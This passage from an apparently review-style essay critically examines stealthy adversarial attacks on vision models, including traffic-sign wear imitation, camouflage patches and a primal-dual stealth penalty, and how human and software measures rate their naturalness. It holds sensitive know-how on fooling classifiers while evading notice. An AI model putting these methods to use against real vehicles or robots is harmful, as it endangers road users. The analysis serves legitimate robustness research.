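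Hu and colleagues' method was much weaker on vehicles. When Fang and colleagues tested it, it lowered average precision by only 4 to 10 percentage points, compared with 70 or more for their own attack. Their attack had much more freedom, however, because it repainted each vehicle completely, while Hu and colleagues' method used a single patch for every vehicle.

Later studies support the claim that generated patches look like real pictures. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), 40 people rated patches for naturalness from 1 to 7, and the new generated patches scored higher on average than six patches from earlier methods. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, and participants rated its patches closer to a real image than those from any earlier method. The questionnaire began with examples of what the researchers considered naturalistic patches, which may have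 influenced the answers.

In both studies, people judged the patch as a picture, not as an object in a scene. A convincing photograph of a flower still looks odd taped to a stop sign. The generator learns what pictures look like but has no information about where people expect to find them.

### Imitating wear on a traffic sign

One answer is to train the generator on how a particular object normally changes. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a GAN on 2,272 images of damaged traffic signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The GAN takes a clean sign and a damage code (a list of numbers that describes a style of wear) and redraws the sign with fading, cracks, dirt or rust. One training loss preserves the sign's content so that a person can still read it.

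Their attack, AdvWT, searches for a damage code that makes a classifier misread the sign. It starts from a random code s and samples 30 new codes within the range

s − α|s| to s + α|s|

The strength α starts at 0.1. If any of the 30 resulting signs fools the classifier, the search stops. Otherwise, it moves to the code that lowered the classifier's confidence the most, increases α and tries again, up to a limit of 1.5. A number in the code that starts at 2 can vary between 1.8 and 2.2 in the first round. At α = 1.5, a number with the same starting value could range from −1 to 5, which may produce damage very different from any in the training images. The search needs only the classifier's output scores, so it works in a black-box setting.

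AdvWT's success rates ranged from 83.8% to 99.7% across three classifiers and two sets of signs, with one test image per trial. Ordinary damage is far less harmful; in a separate test on real damaged signs, a standard classifier was still right 90.1% of the time. The comparison is loose because the images differ, but it suggests that most of AdvWT's effect comes from searching for the right damage rather than from damage itself.

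Irshad and colleagues also plotted success rate and structural similarity (SSIM) against α. As α increased, the success rate rose and the SSIM between the damaged sign and the clean one fell. They set the limit on α where success reached about 98%, so they chose it for attack strength. The average SSIM of the attacked signs was 0.78 on one set and 0.75 on the other.

The curve shows that stronger attacks need heavier damage. They read it as a trade-off between strength and naturalness, but SSIM is a poor measure of naturalness here, because a sign that had really rusted for twenty years would also look very different from a new one and score low. They report no human ratings at different values of α, so it remains open whether heavier damage looks less real.

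A better software measure is the distance between the generated signs and real damaged ones, where lower is better. AdvWT scored 25.46, while an attack that only changes colours scored 37.01. Against a separate collection of damaged signs, the scores rose to 71.64 and 89.34. AdvWT still scored lower, but the increase suggests that the wear it generates depends on the signs it learned from.

For the human study, 32 people rated images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), with 10 images for each attack.

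| Images | Average naturalness |
|---|---|
| Real signs | 4.17 |
| AdvWT | 3.66 |
| Laser beam attack | 2.17 |
| Shadow attack | 1.66 |

AdvWT was rated much closer to the real signs than the two light-based attacks were, although a gap of half a point remained. The light-based attacks are a weak comparison, since a bright beam across a sign is bound to attract attention. AdvCam, which also imitates stains on signs, would have been a harder test. Irshad and colleagues argue that its textures sometimes look artificial, but they left it out of the ratings. Signs with real damage would have been the best control, but they describe their control signs only as real traffic signs.

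In the physical test, they attacked only one speed-limit sign, photographed printed versions indoors and outdoors, and presented example photographs in which the classifier misread it. The classifier was not controlling a vehicle.

Training with AdvWT images provides indirect evidence that the damage they show is realistic. A classifier trained partly on these images identified 95.4% of real damaged signs correctly, up from 90.1%. Training on standard simulated corruptions, such as blur and noise, raised the figure to only 93.4%. Generated wear that looked nothing like real wear would probably not have helped this much. The same kind of training only partly protected against the attack itself, raising accuracy on attacked signs from 4.6% to 50.7% on one set and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the other.

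## How stealth is measured

A traffic sign with real rust can have a low SSIM and still look ordinary, so SSIM alone can't show whether people would find a visible pattern odd. To measure this, researchers have used other software scores, human ratings and, in a few studies, observations of what people do, but these methods often give conflicting results.

### Scores that software can calculate

SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS compare the attacked image with its clean original, while NIQE and CLIP-IQA need only the attacked image. Dai and colleagues use both types because they consider no single measure adequate. However, they test faint digital noise, not patches.

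SSIM compares the two images one small window at a time:

SSIM(x, y) = [ (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ] / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂) ]

Here x is a window of the clean image and y is the same window of the attacked one. μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance, while c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over its windows and can range from −1 to 1. Suppose a window contains black and white stripes one pixel wide, and an attack shifts them sideways by one pixel. Brightness and contrast stay the same, but the black and white pixels swap, so the score is about −1 even though a person would see the same stripes as before.

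LPIPS runs both images through a neural network and adds up the differences between their features at matching positions. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean less similarity. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), a paper on hidden triggers in classifiers, gives 0.5 as the threshold above which people can generally perceive a change. DISTS also uses network features, but it compares their average strength across the image as well as how closely they match, so replacing one stretch of grass with another affects its score less than it affects LPIPS.

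NIQE measures how far an image's pixel statistics are from those of undistorted photographs. CLIP-IQA uses a model trained to match pictures with captions, and scores how much closer the image is to a phrase such as "good photo" than to its opposite.

Suppose someone tapes a printed fire notice to a bare corridor wall. Few people would find it odd, but SSIM and LPIPS both register a large change because text has replaced blank paint. DISTS tolerates changes in texture, but it also penalizes the notice because it is a new object. NIQE can miss a notice that is out of place, because a sharp photograph of it has ordinary pixel statistics. The score could be just as good if the notice were taped to the ceiling. CLIP-IQA is more sensitive to content, but it rates photo quality, and a well-lit picture of something absurd can still be a good photo.

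The measures can also rank methods differently when the changes are faint. *Anti-I2V* (2026) presents a method for perturbing photographs so that video generators can't animate them. Of the six methods compared, it has the worst SSIM (0.80, against 0.82 to 0.86 for the others) but the third-best LPIPS. The paper attributes this to SSIM penalising colour changes that people barely notice. That may be right, but confirming it would require tests with human observers.

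*MAGIC* (2024), a patch generator, uses a language model to score each patch's naturalness and accepts only patches that score above a threshold. The model receives the whole scene, so the score could reflect whether the patch fits its surroundings, but it would still need to be checked against human ratings.

### The PAN experiment

PAN makes such a check possible for attacks on vehicles. Li and colleagues used a driving simulator to render vehicles in seven versions: unaltered, decorated with harmless paintings, and altered by each of five attacks (CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS). They rendered each version against two backgrounds, by day and by night, from 32 combinations of angles and at three distances, for 384 images per version and 2,688 in total.

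The 126 participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. Each saw 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. After each image, the screen went dark and they rated the image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Every image received 15 ratings before the researchers removed unreliable ones.

Unaltered vehicles averaged 3.93 for naturalness, and the most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. MeshAdv scored higher than AdvCam, UPC and DAS, even though those three shape their patterns to resemble a picture, such as a cat or a bird, and MeshAdv does not.

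The score for unaltered vehicles provides a baseline for judging the attacks. MeshAdv scored 2.23 points below a perfect 5, but unaltered vehicles scored 1.07 below, so almost half of MeshAdv's shortfall is not due to the attack.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of suspicion. The instructions in Li and colleagues' supplement ask whether each picture is "natural and beautiful", so an ugly but believable car could get a lower rating. Participants also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.34 after the researchers discarded the ratings that fitted worst with the rest. Removing those ratings is bound to raise agreement, and some of the participants who gave them may have found different things odd. The disagreement affects the score of any single image more than the gap between 2.77 and 3.93, which is based on averages over thousands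 of ratings.

The supplement also plots naturalness against attack strength, measured on a classifier that the researchers had not used to compute the attacks. Stronger attacks generally looked less natural, with some exceptions, apparently including MeshAdv. In a separate check, recognition accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered vehicles and 66.8% on those with harmless paintings. The attacks lowered it to between 35.9% (DAS) and 41.7% (CAMOU and UPC). MeshAdv, at 38.3%, was the second-strongest attack and the most natural-looking.

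### How well the scores match the ratings

To compare software scores with human ratings, Li and colleagues ranked the images by each and calculated the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( N(N² − 1) )

N is the number of images, and dᵢ is the difference between image i's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. DPA is a network that the researchers trained to reproduce both the ratings and where participants looked. E-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS designed to resist adversarial patterns.

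| Measure | Simulated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| E-LPIPS | 0.40 | −0.38 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| Standard network trained on PAN | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| DPA, trained on PAN | 0.75 | 0.43 |

SSIM was the best of the existing measures but still a poor substitute for asking people. Li and colleagues suggest that LPIPS did badly because adversarial patterns corrupt the features of the neural network it relies on. That explanation fits the better result for E-LPIPS on simulated images, but not the results on photographs, where both correlations changed sign. This may be because a simulator can render the same view with and without the attack, whereas two photographs never line up exactly.

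Most of DPA's advantage came from training on the ratings in PAN. This training raised the correlation of ResNet50, a standard network, from 0.11 to 0.69, and DPA's design added another 0.06.

DPA's correlation of 0.75 is for new images of attacks that were already in the training data. When each of the seven versions was left out of training in turn and used for testing, the correlation fell to 0.55, which is closer to what someone evaluating a new attack would face. The correlation was 0.43 on the photographs, which show a toy car in a laboratory with printed patterns stuck to it and so differ from real street scenes.

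### The same attack in a different light

Viewing conditions alone changed naturalness by up to 34.73%. The attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, while the background made no significant difference. The image an attack imitated mattered less than viewing conditions. Switching UPC's image from a bird to a cat, the most natural option, raised its rating by 8.09%.

Viewing conditions could also reverse a ranking. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural from some angles and at a distance of 10 metres. Two studies that differed only in camera position could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues recommend a short test with ten images per attack, covering several angles, but they fix the distance at 5 metres, so the test would miss the reversal at 10 metres.

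In a smaller study in the supplement, 14 students compared pictures shown without an object and preferred a flower, a bird and a cat. Another 14 chose which pictures would look most natural on a car, and favoured a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu. This is direct evidence, though from a small group, that rating a patch as a picture doesn't predict how natural it will look on an object.

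The eye tracking gave a weaker result. People rated attacks as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. An odd pattern might attract the eye, or people might look harder at a car they already find odd. DAS was designed to evade human attention, but it produced no distinctive gaze pattern.

### What participants are asked to do

Altered images are harder to pass off as clean when viewers know to look for changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, participants labelled 50 single images as clean or perturbed. They caught 42% of the altered images under a norm bound of 16 out of 255 and 27.4% under a bound of 8. These figures need to be compared with the false alarm rate, since viewers who also labelled 42% of the clean images as perturbed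 would only be guessing. At the lower bound, participants did label more of the clean images as perturbed.

In a second test from the same paper, participants had to pick the 20 most perturbed of 40 images. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all 40 had been, each by one of four attacks. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Everyone had to choose 20, so the four rates must average 50%, and an attack could score 30% simply because the set included a worse-looking one.

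Dutta and Zhang showed images in pairs, which suits faint changes for the same reason that forewarning does. Pairing reveals a camouflaged patch, because the patch is the one obvious difference between the two images. Duan and colleagues showed images one at a time, which is closer to what a passer-by sees.

Ratings of single images need a control. In *CapGen*, people rated the naturalness of an unrestricted patch at 1.73 out of 7, a camouflaged patch at 4.64 and an ordinary texture, the control, at 5.86. Camouflage therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the unrestricted patch and the ordinary texture. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, 114 participants ranked patches three at a time, and some placed generated patches above real images. But rankings only compare patches with each other, so the top-ranked patch may still look strange.

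The choice of examples can affect a naturalness score as much as the question asked. In *Patch of Invisibility*, three patches from a single earlier method received naturalness scores of 25%, 54% and 100%. A study that showed only one of them could have greatly understated or overstated how natural the method's patches look.

Some researchers reduce the answers to a pass or fail. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, call a patch realistic if at least eight of ten evaluators think it blends into the scene. With so few evaluators, the result depends heavily on chance. A patch that 80% of people would accept passes about two times in three, and one that only 60% would accept passes about one time in six.

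Researchers also rarely choose viewing time with a bystander in mind. PAN's 2.5-second viewing time came from a pilot study and was meant to collect enough gaze data without tiring participants. Someone who works beside a robot all day has less reason to look than a study participant, but much more time to become suspicious.

### Noticing, suspecting and doing something

"Looks natural" is a judgement that someone makes when asked. "Was not noticed" describes what happened when nobody drew attention to the patch. "Would not be removed" is a prediction about behaviour. People may leave a patch up even though everyone has noticed it, and a cleaner who takes down every unofficial notice will remove even a patch that looks natural.

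Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 American car owners without telling them that some images showed attacks. Participants clearly distinguished altered stop signs and roads from normal ones. They then watched a simulated car either overshoot a stop sign or veer into a truck because of a dirty-looking patch of road. In both cases they wanted to take control but did not believe an attack was the cause. Some may have taken the road patch for ice or water. Their wish to take control may have come more from seeing the collision than from seeing the patch.

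*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which introduced the road patch, offers a similar explanation, which is that the public doesn't know such patches can be a hazard. If so, the patches could become less stealthy as people learn about these attacks.

The attack in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) deliberately relies on an innocent explanation, since the leaf it uses on a sign could have come from a nearby tree. The paper calls this "plausible deniability". It protects the attacker from suspicion, but the leaf may be easy to see and brush off.

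*Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured behaviour more directly. In the study, 89 participants rode in a virtual-reality self-driving car that stopped at a normal stop sign and a dirty one, then failed to stop at a third sign carrying an adversarial pattern. In the first run, 42% took control at the third sign. After a short lesson on adversarial attacks, 64% did. The lesson probably helped, but by then participants had also seen the car run a stop sign.

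Even the 42% was measured under conditions that made the patterns easier to see. In pilot runs, people tended to recognise the red sign from a distance and then pay it little attention, so the team brightened the scene and cut the car's speed from 45 to 30 miles per hour.

Participants looked longest at the signs altered by two attacks, SLAP and FTE, and rated them the most abnormal. But they took control less often for these signs (52% for SLAP and 58% for FTE) than for signs altered by an attack that casts a shadow (81%). These rates are hard to reconcile with the lower overall figures, so their ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. Even after the lesson, one participant who noticed a faint shadow thought it was normal.

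Image measures didn't predict these responses consistently either. The L1 size of the change correlated at 0.43 with taking control but −0.11 with how long people looked. For L2, the figures were −0.18 and 0.36. With only eight altered signs, much of this could be chance, but the results don't support using either norm as a substitute for drivers' responses.

A control can also change the meaning of a behavioural result. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), people watched simulated driving videos, some of which had false lane markings formed by sunlight. On a clear day, they raised an alert in 20% of trials with the attack and 14% of trials without it. This small difference is better evidence of stealth than the 20% alone, because it shows that the markings were hard to tell from ordinary light. The paper limits the claim to the markings, and a driver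 might still spot the equipment that produced them.

None of these studies left an altered object in a real place and recorded how long it stayed there. That would be the most direct test of whether people remove conspicuous patches.

### Who is there to see it

Full-reference measures compare an attacked image with a clean one, which a passer-by can't do. Someone who lives or works in the room remembers what was on the wall yesterday and may notice a new poster even if it looks ordinary. Stealth also depends on how many people see the patch. A patch that one person in five finds odd would probably pass Kazoom and colleagues' test, but if ten people walk past it independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will find it odd.

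An operator sees the camera's picture instead of the room, which matters most for digital attacks because they leave the surroundings untouched. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) tests such an attack on a car's camera input. The researchers sat 30 people in the driver's seat of a parked car and asked how often they would look at the monitor while driving, since a driver who never looks can't notice the attack there. At the two stealthier settings, fewer than 20% of participants would have taken control after seeing still images, and none would have after seeing video. The sample is small, but the difference between stills and video is a reason for caution about naturalness ratings, most of which come from stills.

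Even in an unstaffed building, someone may review the recordings later. That person can pause the video and compare it with the previous day's, which makes a visible patch much harder to disguise as part of the room.

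## What changes when the weight changes

A researcher who scores attack strength and stealth separately can change their relative weight, hold everything else fixed and plot the trade-off. This is easiest with image classifiers because there is no feedback between perception and action to complicate the result. Even so, some of the best-known sweeps measure how success changes but not how the attack looks.

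### AdvCam's sweep of weight and area

In 2020, Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. AdvCam multiplies its attack loss by a weight, β, which they raised from 1,000 to 10,000. They also enlarged the altered region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels. Raising β alone increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the region alone increased it by up to 40%. The standard errors were at most 1.13%, so these gains are too big to be noise.

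The sweep covered a tenfold range of β and a ninefold range of area, but the two have no common unit, so the results don't establish that area matters twice as much as weight. The range of β was also chosen because earlier trials had shown that it gave attacks that were both strong and stealthy. A wider range would probably have shown a bigger effect, since the attack would hardly ever work at a low enough β.

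Area and weight also interact. AdvCam's smoothness loss is a sum over pixels, so nine times the area gives roughly nine times the loss for the same texture. The attack loss uses log-probabilities, which don't grow with area. The same β therefore gives attack strength relatively less weight in a large region than in a small one, and the sweep may understate how much the extra area helps the attack.

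The bigger gap is that nobody rated the images from the sweep. The 130 participants in AdvCam's human study saw a different set, in which each image used the first β that worked. The sweep therefore measures how much a larger β raises attack success, but not how much it reduces stealth.

*Almost for Free* (2026) reports both attack success and visual stealth for an attack that passes the whole image through a small computed filter. It measures stealth by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the pixel values get closer to the originals. At a stealth weight of λ = 0, success is high and PSNR is low, but at λ = 0.1, success is close to zero.

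### Removing the stealth terms altogether

Kazoom and colleagues removed terms from their objective instead of varying a weight. Their generator redraws a starting picture as a patch, minimising the sum of an attack loss and two stealth losses. The pixel loss penalises differences in pixel values between the patch and the starting picture. The feature loss penalises differences between the features that an image-recognition network computes from each. The table gives the range of results over three ways of placing the patch.

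| Terms in the objective | ASR | Target-class success |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 73.8–75.6% | 70.2–72.5% |
| Attack and pixel | 72.1–75.7% | 70.7–74.1% |
| Attack and feature | 73.6–75.4% | 72.5–75.2% |
| All three | 97.9–99.99% | 97.9–99.98% |
| Pixel and feature, no attack | 48.0–55.7% | 22.4–29.1% |
| Pixel only | 35.5–42.3% | 14.9–18.1% |
| Feature only | 38.5–47.9% | 12.2–21.6% |

Both columns measure attack strength, not realism. The paper reports that the stealth losses improve realism, but doesn't say how many patches from each of the seven combinations passed its test with ten evaluators, so the ablation doesn't show how much realism each term adds. The strength columns are also ambiguous, because the paper defines ASR in one place as the share of images given the attacker's chosen label and in another as the share given any wrong label.

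Oddly, adding both stealth losses raised success by about 25 percentage points. If stealth weakens an attack, success should have fallen. The same generator could in principle have produced the stronger patches without the stealth losses, so the attack-only training run must not have reached them. Kazoom and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the pixel loss stabilises training. That would be more convincing if the pixel loss had helped by itself, or if they had reported repeated runs.

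One of the paper's tables may also contain a copying error. For what appears to be the same model and patch size, the main results list the full objective at 79.89% with the patch in the centre and 87.91% with it in a random place, while the ablation lists 99.89% and 97.91%. The differences are exactly 20 and 10 points. Both tables give 99.99% for the third placement, where a heatmap of the regions most important to a classifier determines the position, so the jump from about 74% is most reliable for that placement.

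The rows without an attack loss serve as a control. With 1,000 possible labels, an arbitrary picture should almost never produce the target label, yet these patches did so in 12% to 29% of cases. The starting picture probably already resembled the target.

### Comparing attacks at equal success or equal stealth

An attack's success and stealth both change with its setting, so comparing two attacks at one setting can rank them wrongly. Figures in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) show this. The paper compares a traditional attack, under three norm bounds, with a new attack without one. Both attacks compute their changes on one classifier, ResNet-50, and try to fool another, DenseNet-121.

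| Attack | Norm bound | SSIM | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 4/255 | 0.863 | 5.2% |
| Traditional | 8/255 | 0.788 | 15.4% |
| Traditional | 16/255 | 0.603 | 43.4% |
| New | None | 0.781 | 100% |

A paper would rank the traditional attack as stealthier than the new one if it reported the traditional attack only at 4/255, but as less stealthy if it reported it only at 16/255. The fair comparison is at 8/255, where the two attacks have almost the same SSIM. At that setting, the traditional attack succeeds 15% of the time and the new one 100%.

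Dai and colleagues argue that a mistake of this kind has misled researchers about transfer attacks in general. They cite *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 23 such attacks at a bound of 16/255 and found that many of the strong ones looked worse than projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard many-step attack. Dai and colleagues reply that PGD looks clean at that bound partly because it is a weak attack, which succeeded about 32% of the time in their own tests. Stronger attacks reached the same rate at much smaller bounds, where they scored better than PGD on the stealth measures.

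A stronger method can trade some of its extra strength for stealth, which is a good reason not to infer from a fixed bound that stronger methods are less stealthy. For any one of these attacks, though, loosening the bound still makes it more successful but also more visible.

*AttackBench* (2024) also ranks attacks over a whole curve, which shows the model's accuracy at every perturbation size. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that the benchmark combines all the attacks it has run on a model into a single curve of the lowest accuracy any of them reached at each size. An attack's score depends on the area between its own curve and the combined one, and a smaller area is better. This prevents anyone from picking a bound that flatters their attack. But an attack that is best at small sizes could get the same score as one that is best at large sizes, and an attacker who must stay faint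 cares only about small sizes. The benchmark also judges a perturbation by its size, which is a poor guide to how noticeable a camouflaged patch is.

### A penalty that pushes back

Dai and colleagues also propose a method of their own, ST (for "stealthy transfer"). Under an ordinary norm bound, gradient attacks tend to push many pixel values all the way to the limit, which leaves coloured speckle and ringing around edges. ST keeps the bound and adds a penalty on the largest change:

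minimise −J(δ) + λ · max |δᵢ|, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

J is the classifier's loss, which the attacker wants to raise. The penalty is awkward to optimise together with the bound, so Dai and colleagues rewrite it using a second list of numbers, z, with one entry for each pixel value:

λ · max |δᵢ| = the largest possible Σ zᵢδᵢ, with Σ |zᵢ| ≤ λ

Suppose there are two changes, 3 and −1, and λ is 2. The best z is (2, 0), with the whole allowance on the bigger change, so the sum is 2 × 3 = 6, as required.

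The computer then updates δ and z in turn, which is what makes the method "primal-dual":

δ_new = clip( δ + η₁(u − z) )

z_new = shrink( z + η₂(2δ_new − δ) )

Here u is the direction from an existing attack, and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. Clipping enforces the bound and keeps the pixel values valid. Shrinking keeps Σ |zᵢ| within λ. Where a change has grown large, z also grows and counters further growth in the next step. ST does not alter how the existing attack determines its direction, so it can work with many different attacks, and it needs no extra neural network.

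It is unclear why ST works, because the largest change still reaches ε in most of the results, with or without ST. Dai and colleagues suggest that ST leaves fewer pixel values at the limit. That is plausible, but the penalty in the objective is the same whether one pixel value is at the limit or all of them are. The improvement may therefore come from the way z restrains the ten steps of the attack rather than from the penalty as written. Their proof that the method converges doesn't explain the improvement, since it assumes a convex loss and exact gradients, and the real attacks have neither.

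### Did the front move?

A weaker attack would look better too, so better stealth scores alone don't show that ST improves the trade-off. Dai and colleagues test this directly. They computed perturbations for 1,000 images on ResNet-50 and averaged the success rate over that model and seven others. These are the results at a bound of 16/255, with LPIPS as the stealth measure (lower is better):

| Attack | ASR, plain | ASR, with ST | LPIPS, plain | LPIPS, with ST |
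|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% | 32.31% | 0.155 | 0.128 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% | 44.19% | 0.289 | 0.198 |
| MDCSMI | 46.66% | 46.85% | 0.343 | 0.317 |
| DIM | 57.05% | 57.20% | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| GRA | 74.69% | 75.15% | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.16% | 83.00% | 0.214 | 0.199 |
| OPS | 96.10% | 95.66% | 0.293 | 0.257 |

ST improved 62 of 63 stealth scores across nine measures and seven attacks. Attack success hardly fell anywhere, though it should have fallen if ST merely weakened the attacks. Some of the gains in success are too small to be meaningful.

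In two sweeps, ST improved the trade-off between success and stealth, as measured in software. Dai and colleagues varied the bound from 2/255 to 32/255 for five of the attacks, and ST gave the better combination of success and stealth over most or all of the range. For MI-FGSM, which uses momentum from earlier gradients, they also compared two ways to increase stealth, raising ST's weight at a fixed bound and tightening the bound without ST. At similar stealth, raising the weight kept more of the success.

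It didn't move far for the strongest attacks. The table below shows the bound that two of the attacks needed to succeed about 50% of the time.

| Attack | Plain | With ST |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 22/255 | 20/255 |
| MDCSMEF | 6/255 | 6/255 |

Switching from MI-FGSM to MDCSMEF, which averages gradients over nearby versions of the image, cut the necessary perturbation bound by almost three quarters. Adding ST cut it by a tenth or not at all. The bound doesn't reflect some of ST's benefit, which comes from how the changes are distributed below the limit, but the choice of attack clearly matters more than adding ST.

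The same caution applies to ST's lead over attacks designed for stealth. With perturbations computed on a different model, a vision transformer, and success matched at about 63%, LPIPS was 0.042 for OPS with ST, 0.113 for MDCSMEF with ST, and 0.156 for CAME, the best of three stealth attacks. Dai and colleagues give no figures for OPS or MDCSMEF without ST at that success rate, so most of the lead may come from those attacks rather than from ST.

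Other limitations also weaken the results somewhat. The researchers chose ST's weight for each attack using the same 1,000 images they used for the final scores. The average success rates include ResNet-50, the model the attacker had full access to. If PGD fooled that model every time, its average on the other seven would be about 22%, not 32%. No people rated the images. Nobody printed them either, so it is unknown whether ST would help a physical attack.

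The choice of stealth measure can change the verdict as well. Dai and colleagues tried ST on MI-FGSM with three different norms as the penalty:

| Penalty | ASR | LPIPS (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 44.19% | 0.198 | 10.36 |
| L2 | 44.58% | 0.258 | 9.52 |
| L1 | 42.44% | 0.241 | 7.68 |

Success is nearly equal, so this is close to a matched comparison. L∞ wins on LPIPS and on most of the other measures, but comes last on NIQE. (The text credits L∞ with the highest success rate, though the table gives that to L2 by a hair.)

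### Too much weight, and too little room to see it

As the stealth weight increases, attack success often rises before it falls. With ST on MI-FGSM, Dai and colleagues found the best results at weights between 0.5 and 3.0, where stealth had improved and success peaked slightly. At larger weights, both success and the perturbation collapsed. *CAAP* (2026), which tests patches against palmprint recognition, shows a similar pattern for two separate penalties. Average success was highest at a weight of 0.004 on visual consistency and 0.00002 on total variation, and it dropped unevenly beyond those points.

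A penalty can't raise the best achievable success rate. If the measured rate rises anyway, either the search was missing stronger attacks, as seems to have happened to Kazoom and colleagues, or the test differs from the conditions the attacker optimised for. The second explanation fits transfer attacks, which are computed on one model and used against another. A penalty may remove details that fool only the first model.

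Researchers can't assume that a good weight for one attack will suit another. The values chosen for ST ranged from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS, even though Dai and colleagues had already scaled the weight for image size. Picking the best value after seeing the results also makes a method look better than it is. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) avoids this. Its weight controls how strongly the perturbation concentrates on important parts of the image, and success again peaks at an intermediate value. The researchers chose 0.2 using a separate set of images and kept it, even though another value did better on the 500 ImageNet images in their sensitivity test.

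A sweep can also miss a trade-off because success is already near its maximum. That may be why Dutta and Zhang's sweep of IAP's stealth weight shows almost no effect. The scores differ too little (LPIPS stayed between 0.108 and 0.111) to support their reading that stealth improves slightly and then declines at high weights. Their smallest patch worked much less often, so a sweep with it could have shown a change in success more clearly.

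Below the ceiling, there is often a threshold weight beyond which attack success drops sharply. An attack on a single image either works or doesn't, so each image has its own weight above which the attack fails. The success curve is steep when these weights are close together across images. Averaging across recognition models can hide sudden drops. In *CAAP*, most of them came from just one model.

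### Weight, area, budget and time

Another setting often matters more than the weight. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varied both a penalty weight and the maximum change per pixel on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. At a maximum change of 0.01, every search method failed almost completely. At 0.1 and 0.2, most methods changed the label of most images. A penalty weight of 0.1 helped most of the methods, but raising it to 10 or 100 did not help further. Testing the weight only at a maximum change of 0.01 would have suggested that it has no effect.

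Patch area has a similar effect. On 224 by 224 images, Kazoom and colleagues raised the success rate against a ResNet from 19% to 80% by enlarging the patch from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 pixels. Going from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 added only about two points, from 97.75% to 99.99%. Comparing two attacks that differ in both weight and patch size therefore shows little about the effect of the weight, particularly if one of the patches is small.

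Position can matter even more. A 32 by 32 patch fooled ResNet-50 in 4.75% of cases when placed at the centre of the image and in 97.75% when placed using the heatmap. The pattern was reversed for one of the vision transformers, with success rates of 98.01% at the centre and 33.39% at the heatmap position.

Finally, there is the number of optimisation steps, which papers seldom treat as part of the trade-off. Dutta and Zhang varied it for an IAP patch covering 6% of the image:

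| Maximum steps | ASR | SSIM inside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.0% | 0.870 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.854 |
| 2,000 | 97.3% | 0.843 |
| 3,500 | 98.6% | 0.834 |

More steps made the attack stronger but easier to see, a trade-off that the sweep of IAP's stealth weight did not show. The stopping rule probably also hid part of the weight's effect. IAP stops as soon as the model's confidence in the wrong label is high enough, so a heavier penalty can just add steps before IAP reaches the same result. Dutta and Zhang report that this happens at very high weights, and that the extra steps make the patch more visible.

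## Stealth and task failure in robots and navigation agents

Feedback between seeing and acting can help a robot recover from an attack or make the damage worse. A robot may still finish its task when a patch fools it in nearly every frame, yet two seconds of exposure to another patch can make it fail.

### Missed views and finished runs

The television patch from Chen and colleagues hid its target in 98.35% of views but stopped only 40% of runs. An older camouflage attack in the same study, which recolours the whole television, hid it in 85.12% of views and stopped no runs.

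A rough calculation helps to explain the difference. If a detector misses a fraction m of views, and the misses are independent, its chance of finding the object at least once in n views is

1 − mⁿ

| Number of views | Camouflage (m = 0.851) | Patch (m = 0.984) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 15% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 81% |

Raising an attack's success rate on single views from 85% to 98% cuts the share of views in which the detector works by a factor of nine, from about 15% to under 2%. An attack on a searching agent has to fool the detector in nearly every view before it has much effect on the search.

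Neighbouring frames look alike, so missed detections cluster, and the agent gets fewer independent chances to detect its target than it takes steps. In one failed run, the agent still hadn't detected the television after 499 steps.

Results for the other objects varied a lot. The last two columns show success weighted by path length (SPL), in which a success counts for less if the agent took a long detour.

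| Target | Success, no attack | Success, camouflage | Success, patch | SPL, no attack | SPL, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 100% | 60% | 63.0% | 14.8% |
| Plant | 93.75% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 26.6% | 8.0% |
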